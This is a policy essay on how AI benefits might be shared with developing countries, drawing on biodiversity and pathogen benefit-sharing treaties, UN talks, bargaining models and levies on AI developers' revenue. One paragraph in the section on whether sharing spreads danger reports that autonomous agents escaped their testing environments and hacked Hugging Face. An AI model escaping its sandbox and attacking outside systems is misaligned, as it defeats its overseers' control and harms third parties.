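The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries took part, and the next meeting will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance resulted in a summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, which creates no duty to share anything. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights, and the need for international cooperation. The co-chairs called investment and access to technology essential but did not say who should pay. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* highlights the summary's emphasis on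 helping countries develop, shape and govern AI as well as use it.

Even so, access may be the most promising subject for an agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the national statements and finds that participants were divided over whether to mention human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay did, while Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not. Universal access to AI technology was the only recurring theme that, according to the blog, could lead to real commitments.

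Funding is further off. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries gain access to AI, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems. In his speech, published by the United Nations, Guterres said $3 billion was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

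An equal split of $3 billion among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, would give each about $22 million. That is about a ninth of the estimated $191 million Google spent on computing to train Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model. The fund could pay for useful training and shared computers, but it wouldn't enable its recipients to build frontier models of their own.

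The fund was still a proposal at the time of the Geneva meeting. An earlier report by the Secretary-General had set out voluntary ways to finance capacity-building. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes bonds that would raise money now against donors' future pledges, debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity, and contributions from digital asset exchanges. The Cali Fund's $7,085 shows the risk of relying on goodwill, although AI companies might see more commercial value in training future customers than drug companies see in paying for sequences they can get for free.

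A UN-supported network for sharing expertise has made more progress. According to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres to take part.

The United States wants to keep the UN's role in AI small. In September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Yet AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's high-level debate that week, up from five in 2022.

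### What developing countries have asked for

The most representative request is G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva. The group named four priorities:

- permanent support for building AI capacity, including technology transfer and fair access to data;
- "innovative voluntary financing options" to pay for it;
- a UN dialogue that leads to practical partnerships;
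- better coordination among UN bodies.

In another statement in 2026, the G77 asked for technology transfer on "concessional and preferential terms", meaning at below-market prices. Agência Brasil (2025) reports that the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, also called for technology transfer and UN-centred AI governance in July 2025.

These requests are modest compared with those in the genetic negotiations. In Geneva the Group of 77 did not ask for the weights of frontier models, guaranteed hosted access or a compulsory levy. African states had proposed a 1% levy on retail sales for genetic sequences, and developing countries had sought up to 8% of product sales under the high-seas treaty. One likely reason for the difference is that the Geneva meeting was a dialogue, with no treaty text to negotiate. Another may be that China, which speaks alongside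 the group, is a leading AI state that a levy or a duty to transfer technology would affect.

South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, went further. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for mandatory technology transfer, the proposed Global Fund, and support for open-source AI to avoid dependence on one supplier. It also called for governments to treat training data as "a sovereign resource" and for developing countries to benefit fairly from its use. Of these requests, this is the closest to the logic of the Convention on Biological Diversity, and it would face the problems of ownership and origin that make training data so different from plants.

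### Do markets already spread the benefits?

The most obvious objection to a treaty for sharing AI is that AI is already spreading without one. Sending software to another country is much easier than building a factory there. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using leading models has fallen quickly. By comparison, the parties to the Nagoya Protocol have spent more than a decade building permit systems that bring in about $6 million a year.

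Competition may also solve problems that once seemed to need a subsidy. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues noted that no leading developer charged less in poorer countries. That August, OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. Moving scarce chips away from the leading developers could hurt the intended recipients if it delayed better and cheaper models that would later reach them.

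*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, describes one invention that was shared and another that was kept secret. Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from competitors for more than three generations, while women and babies died in births where forceps could have helped. Markets spread what owners choose to sell, and some AI companies may find it more profitable, or safer, to keep their best models to themselves.

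Price is also a barrier. In January 2025, a year of a standard $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. For developers, sending a million tokens to one leading model and receiving a million back cost $18, about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Falling prices will lower this barrier, but they won't help the roughly one-third of the world's population without reliable internet access.

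The market also spreads the use of AI much more widely than the income from it. Third World Network cites an analysis by RAND, an American think tank, which found that American models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%. The figures exclude people who run downloaded models on their own machines, so they understate the reach of Chinese open weights. But they suggest that most subscription money goes to the United States. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, which is a stronger claim than that everyone should have the opportunity to buy it. They accept that one of their arguments, based on human rights, loses force once people's basic needs are met.

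The market objection is a convincing argument against spending public money on chatbot subscriptions for people who already have a phone and an internet connection. It is a much weaker argument against paying for electricity, networks and technical training, where private investment has left large gaps. It also does not address the concern of a government that mainly worries somebody will switch the model off.

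### Does sharing spread danger?

A model that can help design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen. The more people have such a model, the more likely one of them is to misuse it, and nobody can recall the weights after a problem emerges. The damage could cross borders and be worst in poorer countries, which have less money for hospitals and cyber defence. Lagging states therefore have their own reasons to be careful about what they ask for.

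Sharing could also speed up an AI race. Dennis and colleagues cite models by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which helping a lagging state makes it more willing to compete. Suppose winning is worth 100 to that state and it must spend 20 to compete. With a 10% chance of winning, its expected gain is 10, less than it would spend, so it stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 30%, its expected gain is 30, more than it would spend, so it joins. Each competitor then has more reason to skip safety tests to finish first.

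Income has the opposite effect in this example. If the leader pays the lagging state 15 to stay out of the race, the state does better than the 10 it could expect from racing with the shared technology. The payment works only if the state trusts the leader to keep paying and the leader can check that the state has stayed out.

The danger depends heavily on what the leading states share. Money and medicines give the recipient almost no new ability to cause harm. With hosted access, the owner can refuse dangerous requests and block people who keep making them. Cloud companies can check whether a customer is using donated computing power to train a high-risk model. Sharing some tools, such as those that detect outbreaks or defend against cyberattacks, makes everyone safer. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, because a collision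 in orbit is bad for all of them.

Keeping AI in a few countries isn't safe either. The Center on International Cooperation describes how autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The incident weakens the assumption that frontier developers can always control what they build, but it is a poor argument for giving the same systems to more people, some of whom would be less careful.

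The order against Anthropic showed that hosted access does not fully remove the danger. Both models ran on servers the company controlled, and officials still worried that users could get past the safeguards. The objection is strongest against releasing the weights of the most capable models, because anyone who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards unobserved. It is weaker for older models, once defenders have had time to learn what those models can do.

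The usual precautions (monitoring, filters and the power to cut off a user) make sharing safer, but they also keep lagging states dependent on the model's owner. A ministry that insists on a model the owner cannot switch off will probably have to accept an older one.

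## Who has leverage in each negotiation?

Poorer states have leverage in the biodiversity talks because they hold raw material that companies in richer states want. In AI, the leading states hold the finished product that the lagging states want. This difference is the weakest point in the comparison, because a state can usually get a share only if the other side needs something from it.

A government has sovereign rights over the microbes on its territory, so it can refuse access to them or sign a contract itself. The US government doesn't own American frontier models, so it can't give them away, but it can stop a company from supplying them abroad, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. A lagging state therefore has to deal with both a company that owns the model and a government that can block the sale, and a promise from one doesn't bind the other.

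### A simple bargaining model

Suppose a provider and a user are negotiating a deal, and each has a fallback, which is what it could get without the other. In the simplest model, based on John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, each side gets its fallback plus half of what the deal adds. If the deal is worth *V* in total, and the fallbacks are *p* for the provider and *u* for the user, the provider gets *p* + (*V* − *p* − *u*)/2.

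Suppose a hot-spring bacterium is worth 100 to a detergent company that has no other source, and nothing by itself to the country that holds it. Without a deal, neither side gets anything, so an equal split of the gain gives each 50. If the company can instead get 90 from the bacterium's sequence in a free database, a deal for the sample adds only 10, so the country gets 5 and the company ends up with 95. The country's share falls from 50 to 5 even though the bacterium is as useful as before.

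A lagging state that wants a frontier model is in the company's position. Suppose the model is worth 100 to the state and costs its owner nothing to supply, and the two sides split the gain from a deal equally. If the state has no alternative, it gives up 50 in money or concessions. If it can download an open-weight model worth 80, the frontier model adds only 20, so the state gives up 10.

| What the user wants | Worth to the user | User's fallback | Provider gets | User ends up with |
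|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium, no other source | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Bacterium, sequence free online | 100 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Frontier model, no alternative | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Frontier model, good open-weight model available | 100 | 80 | 10 | 90 |

Free copies therefore weaken poorer states in the negotiation over genetic resources, by lowering what they can charge, and help them in the one over AI, by lowering what they must pay. But an open-weight model is a fallback only for a state that wants to use AI. It gives a state nothing to offer in return for a share of the leaders' profits. The fallback could also get worse. If China released fewer models and the best free one was worth only 40, a state that wanted to use AI would pay 30.

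Competition among providers affects their leverage as much as free copies do. Suppose an AI company needs a data-centre site worth 100 to it, and five countries have equally good ones. If talks with one country fail, the company can go to the next, so none can expect much. If the five negotiated together, they could get 50, or 10 each. But the company could offer one of them 15 to leave the group, and both would gain, since the country would get 15 instead of 10 and the company would keep 85 instead of 50.

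The model leaves out several things that matter in real negotiations, including fairness. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, people often refuse offers below about a fifth. Governments can behave similarly, which may be part of why Indonesia decided in December 2006 to stop sharing flu viruses despite the risk to its own people. Repeated dealings also matter, because a vaccine maker that cheats this year will need another virus next year. In the model, both sides also know what the deal is worth, which is rarely true of an unstudied microbe or an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

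### What could lagging states withhold?

Data is the closest equivalent to a genetic resource. Developers have already copied much of the public web, so a country that refused access now would mostly be withholding new material. It might not even control its private data, because American law can reach data on servers that American companies own abroad (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Leading developers also have plenty of data at home. Chinese companies, for example, can draw on a population of 1.4 billion (Atlas Institute, 2025). Health records and recordings of smaller languages are much harder to replace, but only some products need them.

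Minerals look like a stronger source of leverage, but AI chips need very little nickel or cobalt, which go mainly into batteries and alloys. IIED's *Producer countries and critical minerals diplomacy* cites Indonesia's measures to get companies to refine nickel there and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's export controls on cobalt, introduced when prices were low. The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and opening a new mine elsewhere can take a decade or more. Gallage adds in *Wealth without Agency* that China dominates the production and processing of critical minerals. A Congolese embargo would therefore affect Chinese refineries long before it affected an AI developer in California.

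The leaders are also organising their supplies. The American-led Pax Silica is a partnership covering chips, critical minerals and energy, with 24 signatories according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Each supplier has less power to raise its price when such a group includes more suppliers.

Richer countries control the inputs that are hardest to replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Both places depend on others for frontier AI, so they count as lagging here. The Bennett School of Public Policy reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China. A chip factory without ASML's machines can't make up for it with American software, so the Atlas Institute understates such contributions when it dismisses them as partial because they rely on infrastructure that the United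 States and China control. But the Netherlands can already buy access to most leading models, and it has little reason to risk its chip trade to get better terms for Malawi.

Energy and data centre sites are useful to the leaders because frontier models need so much electricity. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Belfield estimated that a single training run in 2030 would need that much power. The Emirates had money as well as energy, and many other countries would like to host such a campus. A host's position usually improves after construction, because the company can't move the building. But advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so the host still needs new deliveries, which the United States can refuse.

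A large market is probably the strongest source of leverage a developing country can have. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its market to demand both frontier models and the means to build its own. India was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, and they call it the largest market open to the big technology companies. No other open market could replace it. But India would have to be willing to block services that its own people and companies use every day. A small country could make the same threat, but the lost sales might matter little to a developer.

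Skilled people are valuable to the leaders in AI, but a government can't easily withhold them. Engineers decide for themselves whether to emigrate, and a state that stopped them from leaving would harm its own citizens to pressure another country's companies.

Votes have produced limited results. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China and many American allies voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, according to the United Nations record.

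A second vote in November divided countries more evenly. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57 after the United States and the European Union objected. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), Russia wrote the text, which calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

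Only the countries that don't lead in AI can supply a majority at the UN, but the leading countries can do without one. Although a resolution of this kind can create a panel or embarrass a government, it can't oblige a company to hand over a model.

### Is cooperation on safety worth paying for?

Cooperation on safety is the closest AI equivalent to the conservation half of the 1992 bargain. A lagging state could police the re-export of restricted chips, protect model weights on its territory, or stop criminals from using AI to attack other countries. Dennis and colleagues list help with export controls and security among the reasons leading states might share AI.

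Suppose a leader expects damage worth 20 if a certain state doesn't cooperate, and cooperation costs the state 4. A deal then creates a gain of 16. If they split it evenly, the leader pays the state 12, which leaves the state 8 better off after its costs. If the leader can instead protect itself for 6, it would pay at most 6. The gain falls to 2, and the state receives 5. As with sequences, the price depends heavily on what the paying side can do without a deal.

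Outsiders can't easily see what an AI system is capable of, so the great powers have trouble checking each other's claims. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable states in between, such as South Korea, could act as certifiers and mediators. They could be hard to replace, since neither the United States nor China would accept the other as its inspector. But only a few countries have the laboratories and the trust of both sides, and the great powers would first have to want an agreement.

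The leaders could also demand safety rules without offering to share anything. Under the chip treaty that Belfield proposes, countries would need certified AI regulation to import the most advanced chips. This is plausible because chip supply is even more concentrated than the nuclear trade, where each controlled good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Threatening to be careless is a poor tactic, because a state with weak safeguards would be exposed to the same attacks. A state with a good record of cooperation can ask for more than one that threatens to cause trouble.

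These levers also belong to different countries. SAIIA (2026), a South African think tank, says in an analysis of middle powers that Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia each have a distinct form of influence, and that middle powers are less coherent than people assume. Brazil's minerals and India's market would give them more leverage if they negotiated together, but each government can probably get something for itself sooner by negotiating alone.

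### What American absence has done

The United States helped create the CBD in 1992, but Senate opposition has kept it out ever since, according to Scientific American. It signed the treaty in June 1993 but never ratified it, and it hasn't joined the Nagoya Protocol, according to AMP EID's *United States of America*. It attends the meetings as an observer, and in one submission it said it saw "no need" for a global multilateral mechanism under the protocol. The US State Department (2017) also sent the secretariat comments on a study of DSI.

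The American absence from the treaty seems to matter more for benefit-sharing than for conservation. It leaves many drug and biotechnology companies, and the GenBank database, under a government with no duties under the treaty, and it gives other governments a reason not to charge their own companies. About 24 years after the treaty's adoption, Quartz's *The US is the only country that hasn’t signed on* reported that analysts thought the absence hadn't mattered much. That may be fair for conservation, since the United States has its own laws to protect wildlife.

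The CBD could work without the United States because its parties controlled most of the genetic resources under negotiation. Brazil, for example, can refuse a sample to an American company whether or not the United States has ratified the convention.

The American position on the high seas treaty is less settled. The United States signed it in September 2023, and President Biden sent it to the Senate in December 2024. The Senate had taken no action by January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction (BBNJ) Agreement (or High Seas Treaty)* (2026). The Senate could approve the treaty without the United States joining the 1982 law of the sea convention, as it did with an agreement on fish stocks. Approval is unlikely, according to the National Law Review (2026), although the Trump administration did not list the treaty among those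 it said it would leave.

It is too early to measure the effect, but the direct cost to the special fund of the United States' absence might be modest. In the earlier example, developed parties covered 60% of a $10 million budget and paid $3 million into the fund. If the United States joined and took on 22% of the budget, the maximum in the draft rules, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion, the fund would receive $3.44 million, or $440,000 more a year.

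The indirect harm could be larger. *Governing the Unowned Ocean* warns that companies and ship operators can move their activities to countries outside the treaty, which weakens everyone else's reason to comply. The United States is also at a disadvantage, because it has no vote on the reporting rules or protected areas.

The United States, which had paid for much of the WHO's work, left the organization on 22 January 2026 after a year's notice. The US health department's fact sheet *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* puts recent US payments at about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million a year in voluntary contributions. That yearly total is nearly twice what flu companies had paid under the flu framework in 15 years. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* adds that the US left $278 million in dues unpaid.

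The United States also lost data it needed when it left the World Health Organization. AP's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* reports that American officials admitted they hadn't resolved the loss of other countries' data, which could give early warning of a pandemic. By then the government was already arranging to get samples and data in another way.

### Buying samples one country at a time

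Starting in late 2025, the United States offered African governments new health-aid agreements that came with a second contract on pathogens. Under the terms described in Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens*, a country would have to send samples and sequences within five days of detecting a dangerous pathogen. This duty would last 25 years, but the aid would run only from 2026 to 2030.

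Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* counts more than 30 countries with aid agreements and at least 11 with pathogen contracts. The consumer-advocacy group examined seven of the contracts. In return for samples, the United States promises to "prioritize" the supplying country's access to the resulting products, but only after meeting its own needs and at the same price it pays. The promise covers only products based "primarily" on that country's samples. Since many vaccines combine material from several places, the United States could often argue that it owes nothing.

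The standard contract also lets the American government pass samples to as many as ten outside partners, including companies, which have no duty to share benefits. Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique gained the right to know who receives their samples, but their contracts omit the ten-partner limit. Most of the standard text remained in all seven contracts.

By contrast, the Africa Group, to which these countries belong, has proposed at the WHO that manufacturers set aside 20% of their products in an emergency, wherever the samples came from. The bargaining model may explain why these governments have accepted much less in private than they ask for as a group. Suppose a country's samples are worth 40 to the United States and neither side has a fallback, so each gets 20. Now suppose the country would also lose health aid worth 30 to it if the negotiation failed. Its fallback is then −30, so a deal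 is worth 70 more to the two sides than no deal. The country gets half of that gain and ends up with −30 + 35, or 5. (This ignores what the donor would save by ending the aid.) The samples are worth as much as before, but the country accepts less for them because refusing would mean losing the aid.

In February 2026, Zimbabwe rejected a US health deal worth $367 million over five years because it would have had to share pathogens with no guarantee of access to the resulting products. The American ambassador then announced that the United States would wind down its health assistance, which was supporting HIV treatment for 1.2 million people. *Zambia and Zimbabwe Back Away From ‘Prescriptive’ US Health Deals* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Zimbabwean doctors and people living with HIV urged their government to return to the talks. Pure self-interest does not easily explain the refusal. Zimbabwe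 was helping to lead the African side at the WHO, and its spokesman said a separate deal would undermine African solidarity.

Zambia's talks stalled over a different demand, access to its copper and cobalt, which the United States had linked to about $1 billion in health aid. This confirms that a leading state values those minerals, but Zambia was not using them to bargain for technology.

Syam (2025), in *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs*, argues that African countries weaken the common system when they give priority to a state outside it. They can limit the damage by sending their data through shared databases, which the contracts allow. Public Citizen suggests that African governments agree to do this every time, so that the United States gets no private supply. This would take discipline from countries that have just signed separately, but they would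 give up little. Kenya and Tanzania signed the aid agreement but reportedly declined the pathogen contract, so other governments may be able to do the same.

### If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty

American absence would damage an AI agreement more than it has damaged the CBD, because most of the leading developers are American. The remaining members could promise each other access to Chinese, French or Canadian models, but not to Claude or GPT. Chinese companies would also have good reason to object to a levy that their main competitors didn't have to pay.

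The health agreements suggest that the United States might instead offer model access or chips to one government at a time, in return for minerals, data or a promise not to buy Chinese equipment. Some countries would do well, particularly those with energy or a large market. A poor country with neither would be negotiating alone. Its hospitals and ministries might already depend on an American model, and the threat of losing that model would then make refusing a deal harder, just as the threat of losing HIV drugs did.

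### China on both sides

China is a party to the CBD, the Nagoya Protocol and the high-seas treaty and a member of the WHO, and it usually negotiates alongside developing countries. In the pathogen talks, those countries want binding contracts for drug companies, but a comparable rule for AI would bind China's own developers.

China already presents itself as a provider of benefits in ocean research. It has taken scientists from countries including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Mexico on joint research cruises and opened nearly 60,000 preserved marine microbes to foreign users, according to *China spielt wichtige Rolle beim UN-Meeresabkommen* (2026), on a Chinese state website. It has also prepared a high-rise in Xiamen for the High Seas Treaty's secretariat, according to Global Times' *China’s Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (2026). Both outlets have an interest in making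 China look generous, but places on a ship and open collections are real benefits. China chooses which benefits to offer, and it can do the same in AI with open-weight models and training courses. It has less reason to support a compulsory levy or a duty to hand over technology, and its place beside the Group of 77 makes it harder for that group to demand either.

China's rivalry with the United States may help lagging states more than China's votes do. If both countries offered equally good models, competition would push the price of 50 in the earlier example towards zero. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists four strategies: hedging between the two powers, specialising in part of the supply chain, siding with one power, and pooling sovereignty with other countries. Hedging is probably the most realistic for a small state because it needs the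 least cooperation from others. It stops working if each power makes its help conditional on rejecting the other's. Brookings also observes that middle powers without their own framework still tend to join Washington's framework.

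## Which payment and access rules could be carried over to AI?

Even a country with leverage can get little from a badly designed deal, such as the seed contract with its free option. Negotiators of an AI agreement could repeat that mistake or borrow rules that have worked better, such as those in the flu framework.

Nobody has tried any of these rules on AI models, so most judgements about how they would work there are inferences from their record with genes, viruses and seeds. A few writers argue for particular rules, though. Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on safety regulation, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on the metered use of models.

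| Design choice | What looks best for AI | Where the judgement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts or a common fund | A standard contract for access and a common fund for money | Inference from the flu and seed contracts |
| Voluntary or binding payment | Binding | Inference from the Cali Fund |
| Profit or revenue | Revenue | Inference from developers' accounts; Irwin and colleagues also favour a charge on sales |
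| Company or state as payer | The company, with the customer's country collecting | Irwin and colleagues |
| Certificates for payers | A narrow promise, agreed before anyone pays | Inference from the Cali Fund |
| Money or access in kind | Both, with the access valued in money | Inference from the flu contracts |
| A package with safety rules | Conditions only on what could be dangerous | Inference; Belfield and Adan and colleagues favour a broader link |
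| Payment before or after the gains | A small payment now that grows with revenue | Inference from Nagoya and the high-seas treaty |

### What would AI developers pay at the Cali rates?

An AI fund could copy the Cali rates and apply them to a developer's whole business, whether or not the developer used genetic data. The rates apply to full years, but quarterly accounts are enough to show the problem with this.

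The Cali rules let companies choose between paying 0.1% of revenue and 1% of profit. Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so it would owe $17 million at the revenue rate and nothing at the profit rate. OpenAI had $10 billion in quarterly revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so it would owe $10 million or nothing. If both chose the profit rate, the fund would get nothing from two companies with a combined $27 billion in quarterly revenue.

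The answer also depends on what counts as profit.

| Payment due | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of revenue | $11.6 million | $17 million | $6.7 million | $10 million |
| 1% of operating profit | $9.7 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1% of adjusted operating profit | About $22 million | About $25 million | Nothing | Nothing |

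(OpenAI's published losses are adjusted ones, which usually leave out some costs, so its full operating losses were probably larger.)

Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out staff share awards and $2 billion in charges for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations. The donation charges alone turned an operating profit of about $1.4 billion into a loss, which would have cut the company's payment to an international fund from $14 million to zero.

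Net profit would be an even stranger base. A fund that charged net profit could collect less because investors valued the company more highly. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares, had risen in value.

Fast-growing developers also spend most of their income on computing. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic更新招股书* that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 57% of its revenue. For that period, Anthropic would have owed $33 million under a levy of 0.1% of revenue, but nothing under a levy on operating profit, because it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. A scheme triggered by profit, such as the windfall clause, could therefore collect nothing during years of rapid growth, and it gives the developer some control over when payments begin.

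Revenue is harder to reduce on paper, though companies don't all count it the same way. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, one developer might report $100 and the other $80. A treaty would need a common definition, but writing one is much easier than working out which sequences went into a medicine.

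At their third-quarter revenue, the two companies would pay $108 million a year under a 0.1% rate. That is nearly four times what flu companies pay, but it would take almost 28 years to fill the $3 billion fund Guterres proposed. At the 3% rate Amodei suggested, they would pay about $3.2 billion a year. Anthropic would have owed $510 million for the third quarter, nearly doubling its operating loss. Companies could easily afford the lower rate but would probably oppose the higher one.

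### Who would pay, and who would collect?

Under the high-seas treaty, developed states pay, but it can be hard to agree on which states count as developed. In Yerevan, whether emerging economies should help to pay for nature became the most fraught part of the finance talks, according to Carbon Brief. Governments eventually invited countries that want to become donors to "signal interest" in confidential consultations. If states financed an AI fund, they would have the same argument over China. A charge on companies would avoid it, because Chinese and American developers could pay the same rate.

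There would also be few companies to charge. Belfield thinks frontier AI governance can focus on five to ten of the biggest companies in the world, whereas the Cali Fund has to find its payers across whole industries. In a group that small, everyone can see who hasn't paid. A developer could promise to contribute only if companies with, say, 80% of the industry's revenue did too, so that it would worry less about helping a competitor. But the Cali Fund's record suggests that companies rarely pay voluntarily, so a legal duty would be safer.

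However, the United States would have to impose that duty on most of the leading developers. Irwin and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by collecting the tax where people use the model. The developer would add a percentage to the customer's bill and pay it to the customer's government. In their example, a 10% tax adds 10 cents to a $1 purchase of tokens. Because multinationals can't easily move their customers, they would find this tax harder to avoid than one on profits, which they can shift to low-tax countries.

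Developers already meter use for billing, so tax officials have usage records to check. Under this proposal, the cloud company that runs the model would first test the developer's token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use for that type of model. It would look inside the system only if the standard rate also failed. The proposal doesn't yet solve the problem of open-weight models.

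A lagging state could introduce such a tax without waiting for a treaty, but its own users would bear much of the cost if developers raised their prices. If those users spent $5 million a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise only $500,000. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt businesses that buy AI to make other products, to avoid discouraging investment, which would probably remove much of the revenue. The tax is a reasonable way for a country to raise money from AI, but poor countries would get a real share of the leaders' gains only if richer countries pooled some of what they collected.

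The leading states could also retaliate. Irwin and colleagues list a veto by AI superpowers among the objections to their plan. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A group of large markets, such as the European Union and India, would be harder to pressure than one country.

For access, a standard contract looks better than a fund or separate deals. If each of the 134 members of the Group of 77 negotiated with five to ten developers, they would need between 670 and 1,340 contracts. If a common body contracted with each developer instead, as in the flu framework, five to ten contracts would be enough. The contract could let developers choose among several options, provided that every option requires them to give something up.

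Flu companies sign access contracts because they need new viruses, and AI developers have no comparable need. The closest substitute may be the right to sell. Knowledge Ecology International proposed making a WHO contract a condition for selling pandemic products. In a possible AI version, ministries would buy models only from developers that have signed the access contract. As with medicines, this would work only if large markets took part.

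### What should a certificate cover?

Developers would ask what they got for paying. Caroline von Kries, who took part in the Cali negotiations for Germany's nature conservation agency, points out in *New Pathways towards Sharing Benefits from the Use of Digital Sequence Information* (2026) that the decision offers no specific solution where national rules overlap with the fund. This left companies with a certificate they couldn't rely on.

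An AI certificate would face more kinds of claim, including national taxes and copyright suits. Governments can't use a certificate to cancel an author's copyright claim, because the claim belongs to the author. But they could agree not to charge a developer twice on the same revenue, as many already do in tax treaties. Suppose a developer pays the fund $3 million on its sales in Brazil, and Brazil then introduces its own AI levy of $5 million on those sales. If Brazil credited the first payment, the developer would owe it only the remaining $2 million.

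Such a promise is worth having because it is narrow enough for governments to keep. They would need to write it into the agreement before asking for money, since the Cali parties asked for money first and got almost none. The promise shouldn't protect a developer from liability if its model causes harm.

### Money or access?

The flu contracts reserve a share of vaccine as it comes off the production line. The AI equivalent would be a share of the computing power that runs the models. 吕 reports that Anthropic spent almost $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Setting aside 1% of that would cost $99 million, nearly six times what Anthropic would pay at the Cali revenue rate. The spending presumably includes training, so 1% of only the capacity for answering requests would cost less. But even a small percentage of that capacity could be worth more than the Cali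 levy, so developers would resist it.

It also matters whether the developer promises tokens or money. At $10 per million tokens, $10 million buys a trillion tokens. If the price then halves, a promise of a trillion tokens is worth only $5 million, while $10 million in credit buys two trillion. The recipient is therefore better off with credit in money, valued at the lowest price the developer charges any large customer. Credit that could be spent with any developer in the scheme would be better still, because the recipient could switch models, though this wouldn't protect it from an American export order if all the developers were American.

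An owner can cut off a user who misuses a hosted model, but weights are harder to share safely. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Each additional country that held a copy of the weights would give thieves another place to steal them from.

Some benefits can be shared without handing over model weights or spending much money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that other states could add their own tests to those that American models must pass. A health ministry could use this to find out whether a model understands patients who speak its country's languages, which would be useful even if the ministry never bought the model. The developer would give up little.

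### Should everything depend on safety rules?

Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would promote access and benefit-sharing and check that countries follow safety rules. The framework by Adan and colleagues also combines sharing with safety. The political case for combining them is strong because the leading states would get something they want. Developing countries got compulsory payments in the high-seas treaty partly because richer countries wanted protected areas.

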